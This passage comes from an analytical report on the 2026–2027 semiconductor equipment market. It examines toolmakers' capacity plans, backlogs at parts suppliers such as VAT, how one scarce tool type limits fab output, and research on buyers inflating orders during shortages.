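The postponed demand may also disappear if chip prices fall before the buildings open, because chipmakers would choose to leave some of the space empty. The second-year shortage would then be smaller or wouldn't happen. But SEMI expects a jump in fab openings in 2027, which points towards the situation in the table.

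### Incentives behind the statements

Talk of scarcity helps toolmakers much as a high market forecast does, and it also makes chipmakers less likely to resist price increases. On ASML's July call, managers stressed value-based pricing, or pricing a tool by its worth to the customer, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). A company that wants to price this way would benefit if customers feared having to wait.

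A toolmaker with competitors also has to avoid looking unable to deliver. If Lam told investors that its factories were full, a chipmaker might order its next etch tools from Tokyo Electron instead. Blaming delays on customers' cleanrooms is safer, because it implies strong demand. Lam and Applied haven't complained about their own plants, but that is therefore weak evidence that those plants have spare capacity. Lam's October warning about components deserves more weight, because customers might reasonably blame Lam for its suppliers' delays.

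ASML has no competitor in EUV, so it risks less by admitting to a shortage than a toolmaker with rivals would. Its customers can't switch suppliers and can only order sooner. ASML still has some reason not to promise too few machines, because that would give chipmakers and governments more cause to support a rival technology.

ASML's July transcript ends with a notice that its statements about demand, capacity and output are forward-looking under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. This US law largely protects companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the forecasts are labelled as such and carry meaningful warnings. It does not protect them from lawsuits over false statements about the present. Dassen's remark that orders already covered nearly all of the 2027 EUV supply is therefore more trustworthy than ASML's later forecast that demand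 will exceed supply.

ASML's forecast is also vague, because its planned supply would "not fully meet" demand whether it fell short by one machine or thirty. ASML estimates demand partly from customers' forecasts, so the shortfall could be smaller than ASML believes if chipmakers have overstated their needs.

### Money committed to new capacity

Toolmakers lose money if they expand for demand that never comes, so their spending shows what they believe better than their statements do. Of the three companies, ASML has given the most precise plans. In April it expected to ship at least 60 low-NA EUV tools in 2026 and to be able to make at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. By July it expected to ship about 65 in 2026 and planned to increase capacity by around 30% in 2027. It also planned a 30% increase for immersion tools, which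 are older lithography machines that print through a thin layer of water. The table applies those percentages to expected shipments in 2026.

| | 2026 | 2027, as planned | 2028, with a further 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV tools | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| Immersion tools | about 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

In July ASML was only investigating the 30% capacity increase for 2028. By October it was looking for ways to exceed 30%, and Fouquet said "we have to do more", especially in 2028 and beyond (Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026)). ASML's public figure for EUV tools in 2027 rose only from at least 80 to about 85 between April and July, although customers kept raising their forecasts. Supply for the coming year seems hard to change, which is a reason to take the predicted 2027 shortfall seriously.

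ASML should enter 2027 already working at close to the pace its planned increase for that year requires. It expects sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. Four quarters at the middle of that range would total about €59 billion, 32% more than it expects for 2026. Some of the fourth-quarter figure, however, may come from year-end timing or expensive upgrades.

ASML intends to raise output mainly within its existing buildings. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is shortening its tests, removing bottlenecks at suppliers and using all its cleanroom cabins for production instead of reserving some for research. If each machine occupies a cabin for 20 weeks, for example, 20 cabins produce one machine a week. Cutting the stay to 16 weeks through faster testing raises output to 1.25 a week, or 25% more. But if engineers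 then have to find more faults at the customer's fab, installation will take longer, which will offset part of the time saved. No published data cover installation time.

These changes need little construction, so they are quick to make but are only modest evidence that ASML is confident about long-term demand. On 8 September, ASML began building a second industrial campus in Eindhoven. This is stronger evidence, because ASML couldn't easily recover the money if orders fell sharply.

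Applied plans a larger percentage increase in capacity, enough to double its quarterly output of systems by 2028. Its systems revenue was $7 billion in the quarter when it announced the plan, so doubling output would mean about $14 billion a quarter at unchanged prices. Reaching that by the end of 2028 would require growth of about 34% a year. Applied expects WFE to grow more than 30% in 2027, so the added capacity would let it keep up with the market but leave little to spare if growth continued at that rate. The company is already planning another expansion that would let it raise output further by 2030.

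Applied's spending so far is harder to interpret. It invested $707 million in the July quarter, but some of that probably went into its new research centre in Silicon Valley. It also hired more than 1,500 people for manufacturing and customer support, but more than 1,000 of them seem to have been support engineers, which leaves perhaps 500 for the factories. The support engineers still matter for deliveries, because a fab can't use a new tool until someone installs it.

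Lam nearly doubled its manufacturing capacity in the four years to January 2026. It has since opened an automated warehouse, described in Lam Research's *Lam’s New Logistics Hub Built for Velocity, Resilience, and AI-Era Growth*, and expected a second factory in Malaysia to start up in the second half of the year, according to MarketBeat. But its capital spending fell from $261 million in the December quarter to $189 million in the June quarter, when it paid shareholders three times that amount through dividends and share purchases. The June figure was 2.8% of revenue, below the 4% to 5% Lam had forecast. Spending on buildings varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and Lam added 1,800 employees and built up its inventory in the same period. Still, Lam would probably have spent more if it had believed its own floor space was about to become the main limit on deliveries.

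Investment in capacity is evidence that a toolmaker expects higher sales, not that its tools are scarce today. ASML could start building a campus in a year when every customer was getting machines on time. New capacity also helps end a shortage, so a forecaster who treats ASML's expansion as a sign of scarcity in 2027 should also account for the additional machines in 2028.

Customers' payments are better evidence of a current shortage. According to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, chipmakers began backing their orders with down payments in the second quarter of 2026, which gave ASML the confidence to expand. ASML's EUV customers are mostly large, established chipmakers, and KLA usually lets buyers of that kind pay after shipment. If ASML can keep the money when a customer cancels, the down payments are stronger evidence of a shortage than any of its executives' statements.

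## Orders by type of tool and at parts suppliers

In October 2026 ASML warned of a shortage of its own machines, and Lam warned of a shortage of components. These machines and components are each a small part of the industry total, but a shortage of either could limit how many chips get made, because a production line needs every type of tool and a tool needs every part. Total spending barely changes in such a shortage. Figures for single types of tool and for parts can be more informative, although fewer companies publish their orders than a year ago.

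### How one scarce tool limits a production line

Suppose a production line costs $10 billion and is meant to process 100,000 wafers a month. It needs 50 machines of one type, each of which costs $6 million and can handle 2,000 wafers a month. Together they cost $300 million, or 3% of the line's total cost. If only 40 of them arrive and all the other tools arrive on schedule, the line can process 80,000 wafers a month, 20% fewer than planned. Spending falls by only $60 million, or 0.6%.

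The same reasoning works for any type of tool. If a line has n machines of one type, each can process r wafers a month, and every wafer has to visit that type v times, then those machines can support nr/v finished wafers a month. The type with the lowest result sets the limit:

output = min(nr/v) across all types of tool

If a type of tool makes up a share s of a production line's cost and a fraction x of those tools fails to arrive, output falls by x but spending falls by only s × x. Castellano's *Applied Materials Faces Market Share Test* (2026) puts ASML's share of WFE at 23.0% in 2025 and KLA's at 8.2%. If KLA delivered 20% less than chipmakers needed, world spending would fall by about 1.6%. SEMI's July forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were each wrong by 6%, so nobody would notice the shortage from total spending.

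The missing machines would be worth far more to the chipmaker than their price. In the example, ten missing machines leave $1.94 billion of other tools idle, or $194 million for each $6 million machine. The chipmaker would therefore be willing to pay extra for faster delivery. If the price of one type of tool rose steeply while other prices stayed flat, that would be a good sign that this type is the scarce one.

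If the chipmaker hears of the delay early and also postpones a fifth of its other tools, spending on the line falls by 20% instead of 0.6%. An outsider could easily mistake the shortage for weak demand.

Real lines can lose less output than the formula gives, because chipmakers usually buy some spare capacity in cheaper tools so that the expensive ones don't have to wait. If a line had 15% more of the scarce type than it needed, a 20% shortfall would leave it with 1.15 × 0.8 = 92% of the required capacity, and output would fall by 8%. A chipmaker may also be able to borrow machines from an older line, buy from a rival toolmaker, or inspect fewer wafers. Inspecting fewer wafers keeps the line moving, but engineers then find defects later, and more finished chips may be faulty. Chipmakers have the least room to do any of this with EUV lithography, because the machines are expensive and only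 ASML makes them.

### Growth by type of tool in 2026

Only subscribers see SEMI's breakdown by category of equipment. Its free releases mostly just separate wafer tools from test and packaging machines. Non-subscribers can get a rough breakdown from companies that specialise in particular types of tool.

The main data on inspection and metrology come from KLA. EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026) reports that process control, as the industry calls this work, brought in $3.75 billion of the company's $4.14 billion revenue in the September quarter. Revenue at two other companies gives a rough idea of deposition tool sales. ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, specialises in tools that build films one layer of atoms at a time and tools that grow crystal layers. It reported record revenue of €1,159 million for the September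 quarter (ASM, 2026). Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of deposition tools, had revenue of ¥88.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales* (2026). Applied Materials forecasts growth for some of its product lines.

| Type of tool | Company | Period | Revenue growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and metrology | KLA (whole company) | July to September 2026 | 29% |
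| Inspection and metrology | Applied Materials | 2026, forecast | More than 50% |
| Packaging | Applied Materials | 2026, forecast | More than 70% |
| Atomic layer deposition and crystal growth | ASM (whole company) | July to September 2026 | 45% |
| Deposition | Kokusai (whole company) | July to September 2026 | 36% |

As with total spending, 70% growth in packaging equipment mainly shows that Applied could make a lot more of it. The scarcest type of tool is more likely to have slow revenue growth and a fast-growing backlog.

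Applied's growth in inspection tools comes partly from the cleanroom shortage. Chipmakers without space for new lines want more good chips from their existing ones, and finding defects faster helps. KLA's slower growth could mean that Applied is taking business from it, that chipmakers want more of the electron-beam tools in which Applied is strong, or that KLA can't build tools fast enough. The last explanation seems the least likely for the September quarter, because KLA (2026) had forecast revenue of about $4.0 billion and delivered 3% more.

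In the quarter to July, Applied also had record sales in deposition, heat treatment, etch, polishing and inspection. With so many types of tool growing at once, only lithography stands out as the one holding back the rest, given ASML's warning.

Market shares can also mislead when the companies' figures cover different periods. Castellano reports that Applied's equipment revenue grew only 1% in the first half of 2026, against an average of 16% at Lam, KLA and ASML. The 1% probably covers Applied's fiscal half-year, from November to April, because its systems revenue in the quarter from May to July was 27% higher than a year earlier. The stronger growth by the summer also means the 1% is poor evidence of trouble supplying Applied's tools.

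Castellano also expects the five largest toolmakers' combined revenue to rise from $83.2 billion in 2025 to $113.6 billion in 2026. Their share of WFE would rise from 71% to 79% based on SEMI's July market forecast, but only to 73% if the market were $155 billion, which is closer to the toolmakers' October estimates. Most of the apparent gain comes from comparing a recent revenue estimate with an older market forecast.

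### Orders at specialist toolmakers

ASM's quarterly orders were useful, but in March ASM (2026) announced that it would stop reporting quarterly bookings and backlog, starting with the first quarter of 2026. It will still report its backlog once a year. ASML made nearly the same change at the same time. The amounts below, in millions of euros, are from ASM's last report with quarterly orders.

| Quarter | Orders | Revenue | Book-to-bill ratio |
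|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 731 | 809 | 0.90 |
| July to September 2025 | 637 | 800 | 0.80 |
| October to December 2025 | 803 | 698 | 1.15 |

ASM's orders predicted the next quarter's revenue fairly well. Revenue fell by 13% after the weak orders of the third quarter of 2025, and when orders recovered, ASM forecast revenue of €830 million for the following quarter, an increase of 19%. But orders didn't predict revenue a year later. In the third quarter of 2025 they were 17% lower than a year before, at constant exchange rates, yet by the third quarter of 2026 revenue had grown 45%. Part of the recovery in orders came from Chinese customers late in the quarter, so it wasn't purely a sign of demand for AI chips.

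ASM now gives only forecasts and remarks. It expects revenue of more than €5.7 billion in 2027, so quarterly revenue would have to average about 16% more than it forecasts for the last quarter of 2026. ASM described supply conditions as "increasingly tight", and Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijf ASMI boekt recordomzet, maar toelevering onder druk* (2026) reports that pressure on its suppliers is making it harder to meet demand. ASM has kept to its plans so far, with third-quarter revenue near the top of its forecast range. But this doesn't prove that customers got all the tools they wanted, because a company that knows parts are scarce will allow for that in its forecast.

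BE Semiconductor Industries (Besi) still publishes quarterly orders. It makes assembly equipment, including hybrid bonding tools, which join stacked chips directly. Most of this equipment falls outside WFE. EconoTimes' *Besi's Third-Quarter Order Value Nearly Doubles as Revenue Outlook Holds* (2026) reports orders of €342.6 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 96% from a year earlier, and revenue of €283.4 million. Orders for hybrid bonding tools in 2026 were already more than twice the total for all of 2025.

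Besi's book-to-bill ratio was 1.21. With orders growing 96% a year, a constant lead time of about three and a half months would produce the same ratio, so it doesn't show that customers were waiting longer. Besi also forecast roughly flat revenue for the fourth quarter. Some customers had asked for delivery to match their production plans for the first half of 2027, so at least part of the delay between orders and revenue was their choice. That makes rising orders and flat revenue weaker evidence than usual that Besi had reached the limit of its production. Besi didn't give the value of the orders scheduled this way, so it's unclear how much of the delay they explain.

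For some other types of tool, the most recent public evidence is sales or profit. Sales at Screen, a Japanese maker of wafer-cleaning tools, fell in the quarter from April to June 2026, though the company raised its sales forecast for the year, according to dpa-AFX's *SCREEN Holdings Q1 Profit Falls On Lower Sales; Lifts Annual Sales Outlook* (2026). Cleaning tools were probably not the scarcest type that spring, unless missing parts had delayed Screen's shipments. Any slack may have been brief, because dpa-AFX's *SCREEN Holdings Co., Ltd. Bottom Line Advances In H1* (2026) reports that Screen's profit for the half-year to September was higher than a year before.

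Lasertec, which makes mask inspection machines, had a lower profit in its latest financial year, according to dpa-AFX's *Lasertec Corporation Full Year Profit Falls* (2026). This is weak evidence about capacity for AI chips, because the need for mask inspection depends largely on how many new designs chipmakers prepare, and one set of masks can print a great many wafers.

### Orders and capacity at parts suppliers

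Toolmakers buy many parts from specialists. MKS makes power supplies and gas-control instruments, Ichor makes gas delivery systems, and Ultra Clean builds larger subassemblies. These three American companies generally publish their sales but not their quarterly orders. VAT, a Swiss company, publishes both. It makes the valves that seal and regulate the vacuum inside deposition and etch tools, so its customers include many toolmakers that have stopped reporting their own orders.

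VAT's orders nearly tripled in a year, according to an October announcement carried by Börse Online. The table combines that announcement with orders and sales from VAT (2026) for the end of 2025, VAT (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 and AWP Alliance News' *VAT net income falls 6.4% to CHF 98.8 million in H1 FY26* (2026) for the second. Amounts are in millions of Swiss francs. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 were calculated from reported growth rates, and the next two backlogs by adding orders to the previous backlog and subtracting sales.

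| Quarter | Orders | Sales | Book-to-bill ratio | Backlog at the end | Backlog in months of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 238 | 258 | 0.92 | 259 | 3.0 |
| October to December 2025 | 305 | 257 | 1.19 | 307 | 3.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 356 | 221 | 1.61 | 442 | 6.0 |
| April to June 2026 | 500 | 291 | 1.72 | 648 | 6.7 |
| July to September 2026 | 697 | 376 | 1.85 | 980 | 7.8 |

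The implied wait for VAT's products rose from three months to nearly eight. VAT aims to produce CHF 450 million a quarter by the end of 2026, and at that rate it could clear the September backlog in six and a half months. Actual lead times may differ because sales include services and some customers have probably ordered for later delivery. Still, the backlog grew much faster than sales, which suggests that supply is tight.

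A shortage can evidently reduce a parts supplier's sales, because the supplier may be short of parts itself. VAT's sales fell 8.3% in the first half of 2026, while its orders rose 75%. A conflict in the Middle East had disrupted its supply chain from late February, and VAT (2026) reported that some components and materials had arrived late. The company later put the delayed sales at CHF 20 million to 25 million, or about a tenth of first-quarter sales.

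Profits are also an unreliable sign of a shortage. VAT's profit fell 6.4% in the first half, partly because it had hired more than 700 people to raise output. PVA TePla, a German maker of vacuum systems and measuring equipment, also had record orders while its operating profit fell, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 2* (2026).

Valves are unlikely to keep WFE from reaching $200 billion in 2027, provided VAT expands its output on time. To reach that total, toolmakers would have to sell about 18% more per quarter, on average, than in the third quarter of 2026. VAT's target is 20% above its own sales in that quarter. If the mix of tools stays similar, that would be just enough, with little margin for another disruption.

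### Waits of up to 40 months

Some other parts seem to be much scarcer. In September, Wang reported waits of up to 40 months for critical parts and attributed them to shortages of specialised components as chipmakers sped up investment in fabs. By Little's law, a supplier with a 40-month wait has a backlog of more than three years of output, whereas VAT's backlog in September equalled less than eight months of sales.

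A toolmaker that faces a 40-month wait for a part still receives the parts it ordered earlier, so it can probably keep building tools at about the pace it had planned when it placed those orders. It will struggle to build more than that unless it has the part in stock, finds another supplier or redesigns the tool. The supplier might also add capacity and deliver sooner than it promised.

A single type of part can cause a serious shortage. Suppose each of the 50 machines in the earlier example contains one special valve that costs $20,000. All 50 valves cost $1 million, or 0.01% of the $10 billion line. If ten valves, worth $200,000, don't arrive, the toolmaker can't finish ten machines, and the line loses 20% of its output.

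Lam, KLA and Applied all predicted strong growth for 2027 after Wang's report appeared, though Lam named components as a risk. Those forecasts would make little sense if the waits were very damaging for most tools. Either the longest waits affect parts that few tools need, or toolmakers had ordered enough of those parts in advance. Sales of vacuum equipment had also kept up with tool production until then. In the third quarter, VAT's sales rose 46% from a year earlier and those of Inficon, which makes vacuum instruments, rose 42%, according to Vaterland's *Inficon erzielt Quartalsrekord*. Billings for all chipmaking equipment rose 45%.

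Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reported in November that Chinese toolmakers had record orders extending into 2027 for etch, deposition, cleaning and electroplating tools, but that late components could also delay the resulting revenue. These companies' revenue grew by an average of 36% in the first half of 2026, according to Castellano. If that growth now slows while orders keep rising, missing parts would be a more likely cause than weak demand.

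A delay in China doesn't always mean a part is scarce everywhere, since American export rules restrict sales of some components to Chinese toolmakers. But where these companies can buy the same parts as Lam or Applied, their record orders lengthen the queue for everyone. Li doesn't list lithography among the types of domestic tool that are benefiting, and a Chinese fab with plenty of domestic etch and cleaning tools still can't make more wafers than its lithography tools can print.

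### Whether parts orders lead tool orders

Toolmakers need parts before they can finish a tool, so parts orders should rise before tool sales do. They could also rise before firm tool orders, because toolmakers may buy parts based on a customer's forecast. Applied shares what it learns from its customers' eight-quarter forecasts with its suppliers, which are expanding alongside it. An increase in parts orders would then be a sign of demand that toolmakers haven't yet booked.

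VAT's orders gave no such warning in 2025. VAT reported that its semiconductor business took orders of CHF 145 million in the third quarter, 22% less than a year earlier, although sales rose 16%. Customers were asking for shorter lead times, apparently so that they could commit to orders later. VAT's total orders rose 28% in the fourth quarter, when ASM's orders also recovered and ASML took its record bookings. Parts orders and tool orders therefore began rising at about the same time, as far as quarterly figures can show. VAT said at the time only that demand had "accelerated slightly", but within three quarters its orders had more than doubled.

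Parts orders rose before tool sales. VAT's orders grew 40% in the second quarter of 2026, and industry billings had their largest increase, 21%, in the third. One supplier in one boom is weak evidence of how long the lead usually is. People outside the industry also can't check whether VAT's orders led tool orders during 2026, because ASML and ASM no longer publish theirs.

The size of the increase is a much less reliable guide than its timing. In the third quarter, VAT sold CHF 376 million of products while toolmakers billed about $42 billion of WFE. VAT received CHF 697 million of orders that quarter. If toolmakers needed all of those products for tools built in a single quarter, WFE at the same ratio would be about $78 billion a quarter, or more than $300 billion a year. None of the main 2027 forecasts comes close to that.

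The excess has several possible causes. When the wait for a valve grows from three months to eight, a toolmaker has to order five months further ahead, and the orders for those extra months arrive on top of the usual ones. The toolmaker may also want larger stocks, because running out of a cheap valve can delay an expensive machine. VAT reported that pre-orders made up CHF 30 million to 35 million, or about a tenth, of its orders at the end of 2025. Some toolmakers may also have ordered more than they will ever use.

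All of these increases are temporary, even if every toolmaker has ordered sensibly. Suppose a toolmaker uses 100 valves a quarter and decides to raise its stock from 100 to 200 over a year. It orders 125 a quarter that year and 100 a quarter afterwards. If it later uses up the extra stock over a year, it orders 75 a quarter. Its orders have then fallen 40% from their peak, even though it has built tools at the same rate throughout. A drop in VAT's orders in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a slump in tools. VAT's sales could also fall if its customers were using up their stocks.

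Toolmakers' inventories can help show how much of the surge in parts orders is stock-building. KLA's raw materials barely changed relative to its sales between June 2025 and March 2026, so it was not hoarding parts by then. But most of the rise in VAT's orders came after March, and because delivery takes several months, many of those parts won't have arrived yet. If toolmakers' raw materials grow much faster than their sales in early 2027, a large share of the 2026 parts orders probably went into stock. If raw materials only keep pace while tool sales continue to rise, the orders were closer to what toolmakers needed to build tools.

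## Studies of inflated orders and forecasts

In the third quarter of 2026, VAT's customers ordered nearly twice as much as VAT sold, and outsiders can't tell how much of that the customers will need. Researchers have studied for decades why customers order more than they need. Two of their studies used a chipmaker's records of the tools it forecast, bought and cancelled.

### Why buyers order more than they need

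Orders tend to swing more than the demand behind them, and the swings grow at each step back along a supply chain. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, called this the bullwhip effect and traced it to four causes. Buyers revise their forecasts when sales change, order in batches, stock up when prices are low, and exaggerate their orders when they expect suppliers to ration supply.

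Forecast revisions can make orders vary much more than demand, even if every buyer is honest. When a buyer's sales jump, it orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra stock for the higher sales it now expects. In Lee and colleagues' model, if half of any rise in demand carries over to the next period, the variance of orders is 1.75 times the variance of demand when delivery is immediate, and 2.9 times when delivery takes four periods. The model applies best to parts that toolmakers keep in stock, such as VAT's valves.

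Whether buyers deliberately exaggerate their orders depends on how suppliers divide scarce goods. Suppose two chipmakers each need 100 tools, but the toolmaker has only 150 and rations them in proportion to orders.

| Orders | First chipmaker gets | Second chipmaker gets | Apparent shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| 150 and 100 | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| 150 and 150 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

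If the first chipmaker orders 50 more tools than it needs, it receives 15 more and the second receives 15 fewer. If the second also orders 50 extra, each receives 75 again, but the apparent shortage has tripled.

The chipmakers have no reason to stop raising their orders there. To get all 100 tools, a chipmaker has to order twice as many as its rival, so if one orders 100, the other has reason to order 200, and the first then has reason to order 400. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that this kind of game may have no equilibrium, meaning no set of orders in which no buyer would want to change its own. A buyer can then justify any order above its need.

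In Lee and colleagues' version, buyers don't know how much the supplier will produce. A buyer that inflates its order too much may receive all of it and be left with the surplus. This risk limits how much buyers inflate their orders, but they still order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

A cancellation fee also limits it. Suppose each chipmaker cancels whatever hasn't arrived by the end of the year and pays a fee f for each cancelled tool, while each extra tool that arrives on time earns it a profit b. Both raise their orders until the expected gain from one more no longer covers the extra fees. In the example above, that happens at

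order = 37.5 × (1 + b/f)

Each chipmaker orders about 410 tools if the fee is a tenth of the profit, and 150 if it is a third. They order only the 100 they need once the fee reaches 60% of the profit.

A toolmaker could instead change how it rations. Under a uniform rule, every buyer gets the same number of tools unless it ordered fewer. Both chipmakers in the example would get 75 whether they ordered 100 or 150. Lariviere and Cachon found that buyers order what they need under this rule. Lee and colleagues suggested rationing by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. If toolmakers favour customers with a long record of purchases, their order books should be less inflated than the example suggests.

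In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Lariviere and Cachon (1999) found that a supplier may build more capacity when its rationing rule encourages customers to exaggerate their orders than when it rewards honest ordering. Even then, its capacity will look too small compared with the inflated orders it receives.

The exaggeration can also spread to products that aren't scarce. In the *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) model, a buyer that needs goods from several suppliers in fixed proportions scales up its orders to all of them. For example, a chipmaker might overstate the size of a new production line to get more lithography tools. To be believed, it may have to ask for more etch tools too, and the makers of etch tools would then see signs of a shortage that doesn't exist.

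### One chipmaker's forecasts, 1999 to 2001

Cohen and colleagues followed a chipmaker's orders from one toolmaker and found that 30% of the forecast purchases never happened. Cancelling cost the chipmaker nothing directly, while forecasting too few tools could leave a fab short of equipment. The researchers wanted to know how much the toolmaker relied on such forecasts in deciding when to start building.

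Cohen and colleagues assumed that the toolmaker weighed the risks of starting too early and too late, and chose the start date that minimised

expected cost = p × c × months of wasted work + (1 − p) × (h × months early + g × months late)

where p is the chance of cancellation and c, h and g are the monthly costs of cancellation, of holding a finished tool and of delay. They then worked backwards from the dates on which tools were finished to the costs that best explained them. With the cost of delay set at 1, holding came out at 3.03 and cancellation at 2.11.

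The toolmaker therefore behaved as if finishing a month early were three times as bad as finishing a month late. With those weights, h/(g + h) is 0.75, so a toolmaker would plan to be late on about three orders in four even without any risk of cancellation. The delays averaged only about a third of a month in the model, but a late tool can idle a fab, which costs the chipmaker far more than storing a finished tool costs the toolmaker. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the toolmaker largely ignored the forecasts because it didn't trust them.

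The estimates cover only one buyer and one supplier. The toolmaker had not recorded when it started work, so the researchers had to infer start dates and building times from finishing dates. Their model explained only 40% of the variation in finishing dates. They also had to assume that the toolmaker was minimising its costs, so if poor planning caused the delays, the method would wrongly attribute them to caution.

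Terwiesch and colleagues, the same four researchers, used a much larger set of records, covering 3,031 orders that one chipmaker, probably the same one, forecast or placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2% of the forecast orders became firm. The researchers estimated how the chipmaker's past behaviour affected delivery times and how delivery delays affected its later cancellations, controlling for each tool's price and technology and for the delivery time requested.

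Suppliers took longer to deliver to a chipmaker that kept rescheduling or cancelling orders. For each month the chipmaker moved an order's requested date, the expected delivery time rose by about a quarter of a month. Each additional percentage point in the share of recent orders cancelled added about 1.6 days. The effect of cancellations was nearly six times as strong when SEMI's book-to-bill ratio was above 1, presumably because suppliers then had other customers waiting.

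The chipmaker, in turn, cancelled more of its later orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues put the increase at 19 percentage points for a week of lateness, but they seem to have misread their own result. Their coefficient of 0.190 comes from a logit model, so it means that a week of lateness raised the odds of cancellation by 21%. From the average cancellation rate of 47%, that is an increase of about 5 percentage points.

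Terwiesch and colleagues interpret the pattern as tit for tat, with each side punishing the other for bad behaviour. Some of it may have been less deliberate. A chipmaker whose tool is late may find another way to raise output and no longer need the next one. Suppliers were also likely to be late at the height of the boom, just before falling demand led chipmakers to cancel orders anyway. The book-to-bill variable records only whether the ratio was above or below 1, so it can't fully control for this timing.

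The shares of forecast orders that never became purchases, 30% and 47%, also don't measure exaggeration. The second study's data run into the 2001 slump, when even an honest forecast would often have been too high. Each tool had only one supplier, so duplicate orders weren't the cause.

These figures are still a reason for caution about forecasts for 2027. If Lam and KLA had based their estimate of more than $200 billion directly on customers' plans, and 23% of those plans fell through, spending would be about $155 billion, no higher than in 2026. Toolmakers probably discount the plans they receive, and customers have already turned some of those plans into firm orders. But a toolmaker that applied its usual discount during a shortage would be too optimistic, because customers exaggerate more then. Growth in forecasts is a fair guide to growth in demand only if the share of plans that falls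 through stays constant.

### Evidence from shops, laboratories and the chip shortage

For twenty years after Lee and colleagues' paper, most of the evidence that buyers exaggerate their needs during shortages was anecdotal. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) reviewed the cases researchers usually cited, including Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola and Cisco, and found no firm measurements to support them. Hewlett-Packard's managers couldn't tell which of their resellers' orders were real.

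Bray and colleagues then provided what they call the first hard evidence, from 73 shops of a Chinese supermarket chain. The shops' managers could see how much stock the central warehouse held. On a given day, a shop had a 9.6% chance of ordering a product when the warehouse had plenty and a 12.8% chance, about a third higher, when the warehouse's stock was in the lowest tenth.

The warehouse filled orders first come, first served, and usually in full or not at all. A shop gained nothing by asking for more than it wanted, so it ordered sooner instead, like a depositor in a bank run. The closest parallel in chipmaking is a company that orders tools early because delivery times are lengthening, as Samsung and SK Hynix considered doing in July 2026.

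Lee and colleagues recommended that suppliers share information about their stock and capacity, so that buyers wouldn't exaggerate their orders for fear of a shortage that didn't exist. The supermarket study suggests that the same information makes matters worse when the shortage is real. ASML's statement in July 2026 that orders already covered nearly all of its 2027 supply of standard EUV tools may therefore have led customers to place some orders for 2028 earlier than they otherwise would have.

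Laboratory experiments let researchers compare orders with known needs. Gürbüz and two colleagues tested three rationing rules in the Netherlands. They report that fewer than 10% of orders were truthful when the supplier rationed in proportion to orders, compared with 45% under the uniform rule. Participants exaggerated more as the experiment went on, and reacted most strongly to the shortfall in their latest order. If chipmakers behave the same way, their orders will become less reliable the longer a shortage lasts.

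People don't exaggerate as much as theory predicts. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012), pairs of buyers competed for limited supply. They ordered well below the level that perfectly rational players would choose, although they moved towards it with practice. *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand* (Chen and Zhao, 2015) found that theory also overstated how often buyers would tell the truth when they were unsure of their own demand. Chipmakers employ professional planners and have far more at stake than these participants, so they may come closer to the theory.

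*Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays* reports another experiment, in which people played the supplier. Participants who received inflated orders built too much capacity, and they did worst when capacity took a long time to build. Toolmakers face a similar delay, since Applied's plan to double its output of systems runs to 2028.

Evidence from the chip shortage that began in 2020 is mostly commentary. The National (2022) described over-ordering as widespread, with each company in the supply chain adding to the orders it received before passing them on, but gave no measurements. Some suppliers took precautions against it. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, held back sales to prevent hoarding and put customers on long-term orders they couldn't cancel, according to Futuriom's *Why the Chip Shortage Could Last Through 2022* (2021). These cases concern chips, which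 are much cheaper to store than lithography machines.

### How much a false promise costs

An order or forecast is better evidence that a chipmaker needs a tool if the chipmaker would lose a lot of money by making it without that need. The table shows the cost of four kinds of promise for a $10 million tool that the chipmaker has a 40% chance of not needing. Under the hypothetical terms used here, the fee is 5% of the price, the toolmaker keeps a 20% deposit, and an unwanted tool resells for 60% of its price.

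| Promise | Loss if the chipmaker doesn't need the tool | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Nothing except trust | $0 |
| Order it can cancel for a fee | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Order with a down payment | $2 million | $0.8 million |
| Long-term commitment it can't cancel | $4 million | $1.6 million |

The ranking can change with the terms of the contract. A refundable deposit may cost the chipmaker less than a cancellation fee, and a long-term commitment is weak evidence if the chipmaker can keep postponing delivery. The eight-quarter forecasts that Applied's customers now provide belong in the first row, but the commitments that come with them could belong in any of the other rows.

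A contract can also limit how much a buyer inflates its forecast by restricting later revisions. Lee and colleagues describe one used by computer companies, in which the buyer gives its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change that forecast by up to 30% after four weeks, then change the revised figure by up to 15% four weeks later, and the final figure is binding. A buyer that first forecasts 100 units therefore has to take at least 59.5, so its first forecast can't be more than about 1.7 times what it ends up buying.

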